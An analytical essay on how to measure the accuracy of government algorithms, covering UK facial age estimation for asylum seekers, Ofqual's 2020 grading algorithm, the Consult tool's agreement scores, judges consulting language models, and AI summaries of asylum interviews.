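The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested programs that estimate age from photographs since 2014, and now uses about 11 million photographs from American visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. According to the Home Office's guide, the best program's error on visa photographs has fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1, and the top systems are still out by around 2.5 years near the boundary between 16 and 18. The Home Office's *How many people claim asylum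 in the UK?* (2026) reports that 83% of the unaccompanied children who claimed asylum in the year to June 2026 were 16 or 17, close to that boundary.

Mean absolute error does not show whether estimates are too high or too low. Suppose one program estimates every 17-year-old to be 19, while another estimates half of them to be 15 and half to be 19. Both have a mean absolute error of two years. If officials count anyone with an estimate of 18 or more as an adult, the first program misclassifies all of these children and the second misclassifies half.

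An organisation can allow for error in age estimates by setting a challenge age above the legal age and treating people as adults only if their estimated age reaches it. Shops and websites that must not sell to under-18s often use 25. With a higher challenge age, fewer children pass as adults, but more adults are treated as children.

Figures from a Home Office test in April 2025 give an idea of how steep this trade-off is. The Independent's *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (2026) reports that one estimate in 20 for a person aged 17½ fell outside the range from 14 to 22½. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve around the middle of that range, 18¼, and that the program also adds nine months to the age of a 20-year-old, with the same scatter. The results would then be roughly these:

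| Challenge age | Share of 17½-year-olds treated as adults | Share of 20-year-olds treated as children |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 55% | 10% |
| 20 | 21% | 36% |
| 22 | 4% | 72% |
| 25 | 0.1% | 98% |

No challenge age gives good results in both columns, because the estimates for two people born two and a half years apart overlap too much. The Home Office's own report warned that a threshold of 25 would class a "large" number of adults as minors. The department has not released details of how officers will rely on the estimate.

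The guide compares the plan with age checks in shops, but shops can resolve doubtful cases more easily because a 22-year-old who is wrongly challenged can show his driving licence. The asylum seeker has no licence to show, so social workers have to assess his age. A full assessment takes up to six to eight weeks on average, and during that time an adult may be living among children. Setting a high challenge age at the border would therefore mainly send more people to social workers.

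### What the tests found

The Home Office refused to release the report of its April 2025 test, saying officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue, but Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy. The testers ran seven programs on 2.5 million images. Most came from visa and residence permit applications, and a smaller number showed asylum seekers. The data included photographs of only about 500 people at their first encounter with officials, which is when questions about age usually arise.

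The report focuses on the best of the seven programs, without naming its maker. On average, this program estimated that 17-year-olds were over 18. It was less accurate for females than for males, and its average error for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls from the region, the average error was 4.6 years, enough to classify a 14-year-old as an adult if the error is upward. According to The Independent, 36% of the people whose ages were questioned in 2025 were from Sub-Saharan Africa.

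Lighthouse Reports also analysed NIST's results for Cognitec, the Dresden company whose program the Home Office has since chosen. This may or may not be the program that did best in 2025. NIST (2026) publishes error rates for 16-year-olds and 25-year-olds at a range of challenge ages. At a challenge age of 18, the program classed more than two thirds of 16-year-olds as adults from border photographs, which officers take with a webcam, often in bad light or at an angle. It still misclassified more than a third from immigration office photographs, which have better lighting and backgrounds.

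These figures are alarming, but they don't predict how many children the British system would misclassify, because they are based on a cut-off of exactly 18 and the Home Office has not committed to one that low. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) attributes the two-thirds figure to the leaked British test, but it comes from the American data.

The program also made more errors for people from some regions than from others. It classed more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa as adults, compared with less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. Raising the challenge age reduced errors overall but widened the relative gap. A West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to pass for an adult at a challenge age of 18, and more than ten times as likely at 24.

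A difference in average estimates is enough to produce this widening. Suppose the program's estimates for 16-year-olds average 18.2 in one group and 16.2 in another, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years in both. At a challenge age of 18, the program would misclassify about 530 children per thousand in the first group and 240 in the second. At 24, it would misclassify about ten and one. The ratio rises from about two to about eleven, even though hundreds fewer children per thousand are misclassified in each group. The ratio is therefore a poor argument for a low challenge age, but it does show that most of the children still misclassified under a high one would come from the group whose ages the program overestimates.

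Cognitec told Lighthouse Reports that it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project. It said that demographic differences affect every program in NIST's evaluation, that its own are low for programs of similar accuracy, and that the differences have complex causes and are often due to image quality. This response has some support. Cognitec (2025) announced in August 2025 that an earlier version had the best average ranking across both sexes and all six regions, and Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* describes both average errors and demographic gaps as falling among the newest programs. But although Cognitec can defend itself by saying it is no worse than its competitors, the Home Office can't use that defence because it doesn't have to buy any of these programs.

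The Home Office replied that the program is an "assistive tool" which does not overrule human judgement, and that officers will always treat people as children when their age is uncertain. It has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, to review the reports of its tests and trials. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the department's scientific committee on age until it closed in July 2025, told The Independent that the department had turned down his offer to review the 2025 test. The Home Office says the new technology required different expertise.

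### Whether the accuracy carries over

A measured error rate applies to people and photographs like those in the test. NIST's visa photographs come from American consulates in Mexico. Its East African group covers Ethiopia, Kenya, Somalia, Sudan and Tanzania but not Eritrea, although Eritreans and Sudanese are now the most common nationalities among people crossing the Channel in small boats. The program's critics have the same problem, because the regional comparison they quote most concerns West Africans.

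The photographs are likely to be worse too. According to the leaked report, images taken at first encounter were "routinely worse" than images of the same people taken months later. Many asylum seekers may also look older on arrival because of stress. The testers couldn't tell how much of the poor performance came from stress and how much from bad photographs, because both had changed by the time of the second picture. The Home Office could separate the two effects by photographing volunteers with both good equipment and the usual camera, on arrival and again some months later.

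According to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*, a coalition of refugee and children's charities doubts that developers have tested existing systems on young people comparable to those seeking asylum. The coalition mentions undernutrition, illness and long journeys, any of which can change how old a teenager looks. WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks* adds that the leaked report's findings rest mainly on high-quality images of people with documents, so the programs might do worse in practice.

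Even with better photographs and a more varied test set, testing would differ from real use in one more way. Officers won't use the program on anyone they are satisfied is a child, so the children it does assess will be those who look old for their age. Suppose the program wrongly classifies 300 of 1,000 17-year-olds as adults in a test, an error rate of 30%, and that officers would doubt the age of only 200 of the 1,000. Because officers and the program both judge by appearance, many of the children officers doubt will also be ones the program gets wrong, perhaps 150 of the 200. The error rate among the children it assesses in practice would then be 75%.

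These numbers are invented, but the effect is probably real, and no published error rate accounts for it. A tester could estimate it by asking officers to look at people whose ages are documented, noting whose ages they would have doubted, and reporting the program's errors for those people alone. As with selective labels, the cases that matter differ from the cases in the data.

### Social workers as the reference

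For people without documents, the nearest thing to ground truth about age is usually an assessment by social workers. They can consider a young person's schooling, family history, development and ability to look after themselves, as well as how they behave with the social workers. The Home Office's *How many people have their age assessed?* (2026) describes officers making the initial decision quickly, often with incomplete information, from appearance and demeanour alone.

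The Home Office and councils often disagree about whether someone is a child. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration looked at a sample of 100 initial Home Office age decisions from 2023–24. Jha reports that councils later made their own decisions about 29 of the people the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. EIN gives a total of 38 instead of 29, but its figure may include people still waiting for a council's decision.

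The Home Office published national figures for the first time in May 2026. They show that it or a council initially assessed 1,885 people as adults between July and December 2025. By April 2026, 949 of these people had a second assessment on record. Social workers had found 326 of them to be children, and 377 were still waiting for a decision. The Home Office reports the share found to be children as 17%, which is 326 out of all 1,885. Among the 572 people who had received a second decision, the share is 57%.

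Charities have published higher figures than the official 17%. EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics* reports on data that the Helen Bamber Foundation, a refugee charity, collected from 85 councils. The Refugee Council counted only young people it had worked with, according to an earlier EIN report.

| Whom the figure covers | Found to be children | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone first assessed as an adult, July–December 2025 | 326 of 1,885 | 17% |
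| Those among them with a second decision | 326 of 572 | 57% |
| Young people in adult accommodation or detention whose cases councils had assessed, 2025 | 755 of 1,454 | 52% |
| Inspector's sample from 2023–24, where councils had decided | 22 of 29 | 76% |
| Young people the Refugee Council worked with, 2021 | 219 of 233 | 94% |

None of these figures measures the share of adult decisions that were wrong. The 17% treats every unreviewed decision as correct. The other figures cover people who disputed the decision or whom somebody chose to refer, and they are more likely to be children than people who did not challenge it. For the second half of 2025, the official data show only that social workers disagreed with at least 17% of the adult decisions, and that this share could reach 37% if everyone still waiting were found to be a child. It could go higher if more people came forward.

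Social workers can also be wrong. In *Inspection report published*, Bolt (2025), the Chief Inspector, calls their process more careful and thorough but "still not guaranteed to get it right". By Woodhouse's standard, a reference value should carry much less uncertainty than the method under test. The social workers' assessment draws on far more evidence than a glance at a face, which is a good reason to trust it more but doesn't establish how much more. Someone could find out by asking social workers to assess young people who have reliable documents, without revealing what is in the documents.

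An imperfect reference can still be informative when the disagreement is large. If the seven people whom councils confirmed as adults really were adults, officers could have been right about most of the 29 cases only if social workers mistook at least eight adults for children among the other 22. That is possible, particularly if social workers also give young people the benefit of the doubt, but it would mean that more than a third of the people they judged to be children were adults. It is more plausible that officers often made mistakes in the cases that reached a second decision.

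Home Office staff have resisted this conclusion. Bolt found a "surprising lack of curiosity" about overturned decisions, and a prevailing view that there was nothing to learn from them because the two processes were too different. The processes do differ, but both are meant to establish whether someone is under 18, and staff should learn from the one that uses more evidence. The inspection report also rejected the argument that an initial decision is an opinion and so nobody can check its quality, calling it "obtuse and vexing".

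The same reference is much less useful for measuring a face-scanning program's error. A social worker may be able to establish that someone is a child and still be unsure whether he is 15 or 17, so a mean absolute error calculated from her estimates would combine her errors with the program's. If the two disagreed by a year, nobody would know which was closer. Agreement would also be weak evidence if she had seen the program's estimate before making her own.

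The best check would compare the program's estimates with documents that turn up later, such as a birth certificate that a family sends and a court accepts. Such cases would be few and unrepresentative, since boys whose families can find their papers probably differ from the rest. But they would provide true ages for some of the people on whom officers had used the program, which visa photographs can't do, however many there are. The Home Office would need to save each estimate so it could compare it with any document that appeared.

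### Whether the program improves on an officer's guess

The government's main argument is that officers already have to guess. The guide says that the program lets them test their judgement against an estimate "with known limits to its accuracy". This is a fair point, and critics who look only at the program's errors miss it. Inspectors saw some detailed, well-reasoned decisions, but others relied on generic physical features and debatable readings of a person's demeanour. A program that is out by 2.5 years might estimate age better than a tired officer. It also gives the same answer every time it is given the same photograph, and testers can run it on millions of faces.

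The argument depends on how wrong officers are, and the guide gives no figure for this. The Home Office could get a rough one by having officers estimate the ages of people with documents and running the program on the same people. Officers would have to meet these people in person, because officers also judge demeanour. The Home Office would also have to count an officer as wrong only for finding that a child was significantly over 18, because that is the standard officers apply.

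Even a program that beat officers in such a contest might not improve their decisions. A second opinion is most useful when its errors fall in different cases from those of the first. Here both opinions are based on the same face, so both may well be wrong about a 16-year-old who looks 20, and the officer will then be more confident in a wrong answer. The guide promises frontline staff "greater confidence", but that would help only when they are right. Whether officers would feel able to disagree with the program is a question about human review, the requirement that a person consider a system's output before deciding.

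The program's value therefore depends on the rule for using it. If a low estimate could stop officers from treating someone as an adult, but a high one could never count against him, the program could correct some of the mistakes behind the 326 cases. Because it tends to overestimate the ages of African teenagers, it would help them less, but it would not give officers a new reason to disbelieve them. Under this rule, more adults would reach social workers as supposed children, and councils would need the staff to assess them. Ministers have mostly presented the program as a way to catch adults who pose as children. To use it that way, officers would have to give weight to high estimates, and a mistaken one could lead them to treat a child as an adult.

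### A grade for an exam that nobody sat

Some facts can never be looked up because they concern events that did not happen. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's school exams in England because of the pandemic, but pupils still needed grades to get into universities and jobs. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to estimate the grade each pupil would have earned.

Teachers submitted the grade they thought each pupil would have got in each subject, and ranked the pupils. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so for large classes it used only the ranking. It started from the grades the school's pupils had achieved in that subject in recent years. It then adjusted them according to how well the 2020 pupils had done in earlier exams compared with their predecessors, and gave out the resulting grades in order of rank. Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, and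 slightly larger classes got a mixture of teachers' grades and calculated ones.

Suppose 20 pupils take chemistry at a school where one pupil in ten has usually got an A* and one in 20 has failed. If this year's pupils have earlier results similar to those of previous pupils, the algorithm gives an A* to the top two and fails the one ranked last, even if that pupil would have passed. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently got an A* would find it very hard to get one.

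Ofqual tested several versions of the algorithm by using grades from earlier years to predict those of 2019, which it already knew. In many of the larger subjects at A-level, the exams that decide most university places, the version it chose gave about six in ten pupils the exact grade they had earned. Most of the others were one grade out. But teachers had not ranked their pupils in 2019, so Ofqual ranked them by their actual exam marks. It therefore tested the algorithm as if teachers would put their pupils in the right order, and the algorithm would almost certainly have done worse with teachers' real rankings.

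As with the asylum seekers, Ofqual measured its method's accuracy on people whose results it had and applied the method to people whose results it didn't have. One advantage was that the pupils of 2020 came from the same schools and had taken the same courses as the earlier pupils. But the answer was less definite. In earlier research on marking, Ofqual estimated that a pupil's chance of receiving the grade a senior examiner would have given was 96% in maths but only 52% in the combined A-level in English language and literature. A pupil might have got a B from one marker and a C from another, and her performance could also have depended on how well she slept the night before. It may be more accurate to say that she had some chance of each grade than that she would have earned one particular grade.

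When pupils received their A-level results on 13 August 2020, about 39% of the grades were lower than their teachers had proposed. Many pupils lost university places, and some protested in the streets. Private schools saw the largest rise in top grades, partly because they had more small classes, where teachers' grades were kept. Critics objected that a pupil's result could depend on how earlier pupils at her school had done. The national distribution of grades looked reasonable, but it didn't explain why a particular pupil had received a C. On 17 August the government and Ofqual withdrew the algorithm's grades, and each pupil received the teacher's grade unless the algorithm's was higher.

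About 38% of A-level entries then got an A or A*, compared with about 25% the year before. Ability across a whole country is unlikely to change that much in a year, so teachers had almost certainly been too generous overall. Nobody could say which pupils had benefited. Ofqual allowed pupils to sit exams that autumn, but those exams measured what they could do in October after months of disrupted teaching.

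## When people disagree about what the right answer is

Suppose a woman tells a government consultation on cosmetic procedures that her sister's lip filler went wrong, and that the clinic had closed by the time she complained. One official files this under patient safety, another under compensation, and a third under both. An asylum seeker without papers still has a date of birth that a missing document could confirm, but no document would show which of these officials is right. Testers who have no such record to check a program's answers against usually measure how often it agrees with people. How much that tells them depends partly on why the people disagree with each other.

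### Carelessness, vagueness and dispute

Labellers sometimes make careless mistakes. In an early test of Consult, the British government's program for sorting consultation responses, two policy advisers each labelled 200 responses to each of three questions. *Consult*, the program's public register entry from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), reports that the advisers made procedural mistakes in 29 of 1,200 cases, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. Having more people label each response can reduce such errors. If three people each make mistakes in 10% of cases, independently, the majority answer will be wrong in fewer than 3%.

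Careful labellers can still disagree if a category is vague. If nobody has said whether a clinic closure counts as a patient safety issue, asking a hundred more people will only show that opinion is split. Someone has to decide, for example, that "patient safety" covers only physical harm. Extra labels help show where such a decision is needed, and once someone has made it, most of the disagreement should disappear.

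Other disagreements remain whatever definition is chosen. The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956) argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* that the proper use of some concepts involves "endless disputes about their proper uses". His examples include art, democracy and social justice. People use these words to praise something complicated, and they weigh its parts differently. Two people may agree on every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is a democracy, because one cares most about majority rule and the other about equal participation. A labelling guide that defined "democracy" as majority rule could produce near-perfect agreement, but it would be taking one side. The COMPAS dispute was partly of this kind, since ProPublica and Northpointe had different ideas of fairness.

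Gallie thought these people were really disagreeing, because both claim to be continuing the same achievement and each can offer reasons that may persuade the other. An obvious objection is that they are just using one word for two things, so the guide could give each its own name. Separate names would help a labeller, but a minister who has to decide whether a benefit cut is fair would still have to choose which kind of fairness should count.

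Showing two labellers each other's answers can reveal why they disagree. A careless labeller will usually correct the mistake. Someone struggling with a vague category will accept any sensible ruling on what it covers, but someone with a view about fairness will argue with the ruling. Collecting more data of the same kind resolves only the disagreements caused by carelessness.

### How Consult sorts responses

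The British government runs around 600 consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials or contractors traditionally read a sample, list the themes, and then note which themes each response mentions. The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers in the department, built Consult to do most of this with a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. The version in the register used OpenAI's GPT-4o.

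Consult first adds background to the consultation question and classifies each response as for or against the proposal. It then lists the themes in each batch of responses, merges duplicates, and rewords the themes neutrally. In a consultation on food advertising, for example, one theme might be "making healthy food cheaper". Officials can change the list before Consult assigns each response all the themes that apply.

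Consult's first live trial was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating procedures such as lip fillers and laser hair removal. The consultation drew over 2,000 responses to six open questions, according to the press release *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*. Four Scottish officials read Consult's suggested themes alongside sample responses and asked for changes. They split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into one for each characteristic, because they knew which distinctions the policy would need. They found reviewing the themes slow and tiring, and said afterwards that they should have changed less.

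Six reviewers then divided the responses among themselves. For each response, they saw the themes Consult had assigned and corrected any they disagreed with, taking a median of 23 seconds. *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports that the reviewers changed nothing in 60% of responses and that Consult's average F1 score was 0.76.

### F1 and kappa

F1 combines precision and recall in one number. Suppose people assign 100 themes to a set of responses, the tool assigns 110, and 80 of these match. The tool's precision is 80 out of 110, or 73%, and its recall is 80 out of 100. F1 is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of themes that both sides assigned:

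F1 = 2 × 80 / (100 + 110) = 0.76.

An F1 score of 1 means the two sets of themes are identical, and 0 means they have none in common. If Consult assigned themes A and B to a response and the reviewer wanted A, B and C, the score was 2 × 2 / 5, or 0.8. Makinson and colleagues calculated F1 for each response and averaged the results, so that responses with many themes would not dominate.

F1 treats the reviewer's answer as correct, which Makinson and colleagues admit is a convenience. The score would be the same if the tool's answer were treated as correct instead, so it cannot show whether the reviewer or the tool made the mistakes.

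Cohen's kappa makes no assumption about who is right. It is an agreement measure that allows for the matches two people would produce by chance. Suppose two readers each apply the theme "cost" to 30 of 100 responses, as follows:

| | Second reader applies "cost" | Second reader does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader applies "cost" | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| First reader does not | 10 | 60 | 70 |
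| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 80 responses. But if each had picked 30 responses at random, they would both have applied the theme to about 9 responses and both left it off about 49, and so agreed on 58. Kappa is the share of the remaining 42% on which they agreed:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

The correction matters most for rare themes. If two readers each apply a theme to five responses in 100, and only one of those responses is the same, they still agree on 92 responses, because both applied the theme to one and neither applied it to 91. Their kappa is only 0.16.

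The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares how people and a similar tool, which the department built with the Alan Turing Institute, labelled ten questions. On average, people agreed with each other on 92% of decisions about whether a theme was present, but their kappa was 0.52 (for most questions, this was Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two readers). The percentage is higher because most themes are absent from most responses, and it is easy to agree that a theme is absent.

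Kappa can be low for a rare theme even when readers disagree on only a few responses, and it is calculated as if people who are unsure guess at random, which professionals seldom do. The label given to a kappa value also depends on the scale used. In a test on a slightly different set of questions, agreement between the department's tool and people had a kappa of 0.71, which is "substantial" on one common scale and "moderate" on a stricter one.

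### When the tool agrees with people more than they agree with each other

If two competent people give different answers, no program can match both, so human disagreement limits the score a tool can be expected to reach against any one reader. In an earlier test of Consult, on another consultation, two reviewers had an F1 of 0.81 with each other and chose identical themes for 62% of responses. Consult's score of 0.76 in Scotland looks good by comparison.

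Later evaluations seemed better still. Consult's next big test was the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. Its F1 was 0.79 against one group of reviewers and 0.82 against another, while the two groups scored 0.74 against each other. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers. Consult scored 0.816 against a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other.

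The Incubator for AI concluded that Consult maps themes at least as well as people do. But the reviewers in all three live trials were correcting Consult's answers, and this alone can make Consult appear to agree with people better than people agree with each other, whether its answers are good or bad. Suppose two reviewers each independently change Consult's answer for 30 responses in 100. Each matches Consult on the other 70. Both leave about 49 responses unchanged and both change about nine, so they match each other on about 58 at most.

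The water figures fit this explanation. *Insights*, the Incubator for AI's list of its evaluations, reports that reviewers left 64% to 69% of responses unchanged, and that at least one reviewer matched Consult exactly on 83%. If 64% and 69% are the figures for the two groups, both groups must have left the same 50% or so of responses unchanged. The groups gave identical answers for 55% of responses, so nearly all the answers they agreed on were ones that neither had changed. The press release compares the 83% with the 55%, which is unfair to the reviewers, because Consult's answer could match either group's, while each group's answer could match only the other's.

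An excellent tool could produce these numbers too. If Consult gave the answer most people would give, and each reviewer sometimes gave a different one, Consult would be closer to each reviewer than the reviewers were to each other. Telling the two explanations apart requires having people label responses before they see the tool's answers.

The Department for Transport did this for most of its comparison. The tool's average kappa with people was 0.56, slightly higher than the 0.52 between people. This is the best evidence that a tool of this kind can agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. But most of the labellers were paid online workers, and the researchers discarded 11% of one dataset because workers failed attention checks. On one question, two of the department's researchers wrote a list of themes together, discussed additions, and separately labelled 50 responses.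 Their kappa was 0.77, and the tool's was 0.60. One question is limited evidence, but it suggests that the achievable level of agreement is higher when people prepare properly.

The department also tested its tool the way the Incubator for AI had, by asking researchers to correct the tool's answers. The tool's F1 score was 0.93 in this test, compared with 0.75 when people had worked without seeing its answers. The two tests used different questions, so seeing the answers may explain only part of the gap.

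Whether Consult did as well as people in its early test depends on the comparison. A senior adviser judged the right answer for each response. On themes, Consult matched these answers 62% of the time, while the two junior advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time, so the people did better. But the junior advisers matched each other only 62% of the time, and by that standard Consult did as well as a person.

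Scores can also change sharply within one evaluation. A campaign website sent its own batch of responses to the disability benefits consultation. In the first round of checking these responses, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two sets of reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the second round, it scored about 0.86 against a single reviewer. The Incubator for AI calls this a marked improvement and suggests that Consult may surpass the usual level of agreement between people, but does not explain the jump. A change in the list of themes or in how reviewers worked seems more likely than a sudden improvement in Consult itself.

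Even blind agreement doesn't show that an answer is right, because people and a language model can misread a sentence in the same way. If someone writes "Wonderful, another Botox bar on the high street", a tired official and the model may both miss the sarcasm and count it as support. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance but not for shared mistakes, which are likely to be common because language models learn from what people write.

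Consult's developers partly avoided this problem by generating artificial responses whose themes they already knew. But artificial text may be too easy. The Department for Transport cites a study in which language models did much better at finding themes in such text than in real responses. A better check would be to show a few hundred randomly chosen respondents the themes assigned to their responses and ask whether these captured what they meant. That would come close to ground truth about individual responses, though it wouldn't show whether the list of themes was good.

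### Views that a good average leaves out

A tool can score well while missing one view completely. Suppose people assign 1,000 themes, 20 of them about the risk to patients with a rare skin condition. If the tool gets the other 980 right and misses all 20, its F1 is 2 × 980 / 1,980, or 0.99.

In the Scottish trial, both Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if it gave a reason that was not on the list of themes. Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given" because they thought the person had given a reason. Some of these corrections were mistakes, and reviewers also used "Other" for general negativity. The reviewers later thought that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's original long list. Consult and the officials had cut those themes when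 they shortened the list, before anyone measured how well Consult assigned responses to it.

In the disability benefits evaluation, reviewers marked only 4.5% of answers "None of the above". The Incubator for AI reasonably concludes that the list missed no common theme. But 4.5% is nearly 3,200 of the 70,738 answers in that round, and a rare objection that the list left out would be among them.

The Incubator for AI also tested whether Consult worked less well for disabled people, and found average scores of 0.819 for those who reported a disability and 0.815 for those who did not. The Department for Transport found no consistent pattern by age, sex, education or ethnicity. These results are useful, but a tool can perform equally well for every group and still miss unusual opinions in all of them.

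Consult's developers reply that officials care about which themes are most common, and that corrections hardly changed the rankings. In Scotland, themes moved by an average of 0.4 to 1.25 places, depending on the question. Makinson and colleagues illustrate this with the question that had the fewest themes, where none moved more than one place. But the top two themes swapped ranks, as correction lowered the first from 318 responses to 250 and raised the second from 277 to 329. On four of the other five questions, at least one theme moved four or five places. In the disability benefits evaluation, themes moved half a place on average, but the developers left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses.

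The reply is good if the officials only want to know what most respondents talked about. They often shouldn't rely on that, because people choose whether to respond. Under the Department for Transport's own guidance, staff should write that a view was "dominant", not that 47% of respondents held it. For the same reason, a theme's rank is a poor guide to its importance. One surgeon's account of a complication nobody else mentioned may matter more to a law on cosmetic procedures than 300 people's worries about cost. The department's tool therefore lists rare but potentially important points separately for officials to review.

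The water review is an extreme case. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345 (96%) came through four campaigns. The Commission considered two campaigns separately because their answers did not fit its questionnaire. The number of people who raised a theme therefore partly reflected which questions the campaigners had asked. Policy experts read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities individually. *Government-built AI 'Consult' Saves Thousands of Staff Days* (Horton, 2025) says the analysis informed the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but the decision did not depend on Consult's counts alone.

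The government has said it will soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response, although they will still review the themes and be able to search the results. If officials check only a sample, it should include extra responses that Consult did not assign to a theme, because unusual views are likely to be among them.

### What expert labels leave out

Experts may agree on a label that leaves out most of what they know. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Sarah Lebovitz, Natalia Levina and Hila Lifshitz-Assaf followed managers at a major American hospital who were evaluating five AI tools. Each tool had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met the managers' expectations when they tried it in practice.

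The managers looked for the reason and began to question the labels. A label records what the researchers call "know-what", such as the conclusion that a scan shows a tumour. The experts who supply it may be far from sure, and in their daily work they deal with this doubt through "know-how", for instance by looking at older scans, reading the patient's history or asking a colleague. The labels recorded neither the doubt nor these steps, so a tool could reproduce the labels accurately and still be a poor substitute for the experts' judgement.

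This study covered one hospital and five tools, and newer systems can use a patient's history along with the scan. But for any tool with a high score, it is worth asking, as the managers did, how the experts produced the labels and whether they work the same way when making real decisions. The officials in Scotland who spent 23 seconds on each response were checking themes, whereas an official deciding how to regulate lip fillers might call the surgeon.

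### Asking a language model what a word means

Some American judges have started to consult language models about disputed words. Courts generally give an undefined word in a contract or a law its ordinary meaning, which judges usually look up in dictionaries. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a landscaper whose insurance covered "landscaping" had installed a ground-level trampoline on which a child was later hurt. Federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful, so he asked ChatGPT and got the answer that installing such a trampoline could be landscaping. The court decided the case on other grounds, and Newsom described his experiment in a separate opinion.

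Newsom argued that language models may reflect how people actually use words because they learn from huge amounts of everyday writing. He also said that they are cheap and open to anyone, and that they can take context into account, whereas a dictionary often gives several meanings and leaves the judge to pick one. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman similarly argue that language models could help courts estimate what the parties to a contract meant, at a price ordinary litigants could afford.

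Newsom acknowledged that models sometimes generate false information, that their training data leaves out much of what people say without writing it down, and that a lawyer could try several models or wordings and report only the answer that suited the client. Data leakage is another danger, because a model trained after 2024 may have Newsom's opinion in its training data. Its answer about trampolines would then not be independent evidence of how other people talk.

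Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom considered whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. He asked three models the same question about the phrase ten times each. The wording of the 30 answers varied but their substance was much the same, and he compared the variation to the way ordinary people differ when they explain a word. The models were fairly consistent when asked the same question, but the test does not show how they would have answered if he had asked it differently.

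Researchers tested that in 2025. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* found that models' judgements about legal texts depended heavily on how he worded the question, which model he used and how he turned its output into an answer. He also compared the models' answers with a survey of people and found that the models were poor at judging ordinary meaning. He traced part of the problem to the later stages of training, in which developers adjust how a model answers. *Not Ready for the Bench*, by Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues, found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion, and that models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with people's.

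Developers have since released much stronger models, which may answer more consistently. A judge who wants to rely on one could check by asking it the question in many forms and comparing its answers with a survey of how people use "landscaping". How people use the word is a question of fact that a survey can answer, so a court that runs one has less need of the model.

A survey might show that 60% of people would call the trampoline landscaping and 40% would not, but the court would still have to decide what follows from the split. American courts often resolve an ambiguous insurance policy in favour of the customer, so the disagreement itself could settle the case, and a model's yes-or-no answer would hide it. The American constitution uses the word "cruel" to limit punishment, and judges who knew exactly how people use that word would still disagree about which punishments are cruel.

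## How hard different machine outputs are to check

A court could find out how people use the word "landscaping" by commissioning a survey, but that would take weeks, and ChatGPT answers in seconds. Without the survey, nobody knows whether ChatGPT's answer is right, but if the judge commissions one, ChatGPT has saved no time. Public bodies face the same choice between checking an output and relying on it unchecked with most of the systems they buy to save work. The choice depends on how much time, money and expertise someone needs to find out whether the output is right.

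What matters is how this cost compares with the cost of doing the job by hand. Suppose a job takes a person *T* minutes, checking the machine's version takes *V* minutes, and a share *e* of those versions are wrong, so that someone has to do them again. Checking every version then takes an average of *V* + *eT* minutes per job, and the machine saves time only if

*V* < (1 − *e*) × *T*.

A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve and two minutes to check, so a program that got half its sudokus wrong would still save time. A summary of a long interview is much harder to check, because the only way to be sure it leaves out nothing important is to read the interview, which takes the time the summary was meant to save.

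| Output | How someone can check it | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Run a program that tests every step | Whether the theorem says what people think it says |
| Answer about a published policy | Open the document and read the passage | Whether another passage matters more |
| Summary of an interview | Read the whole transcript | How much an omission matters |
| Forecast | Wait for the event | Whether the forecaster was skilful or lucky |
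| Policy advice | Try the option, where that is possible | What the rejected option would have done, and whose interests should count most |

### Summaries of asylum interviews

An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, and the caseworker who decides the claim has to work through it. The Home Office gives caseworkers two tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses the transcript, and the Asylum Policy Search tool answers questions about the claimant's country using the department's policy notes.

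The department tried both tools in 2024. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), caseworkers who had a summary got through a transcript 23 minutes faster than a comparison group, a saving of 32%, so the comparison group took about 72 minutes. If someone had to read the transcript for that long to check each summary, the check would take about three times as long as the 23 minutes saved.

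During the pilot, technical specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew the 9% they found inaccurate or incomplete. Even after this, 23% of surveyed users said they were not fully confident in the summaries. That figure is often quoted, but it represents only six of the 26 people who answered the survey.

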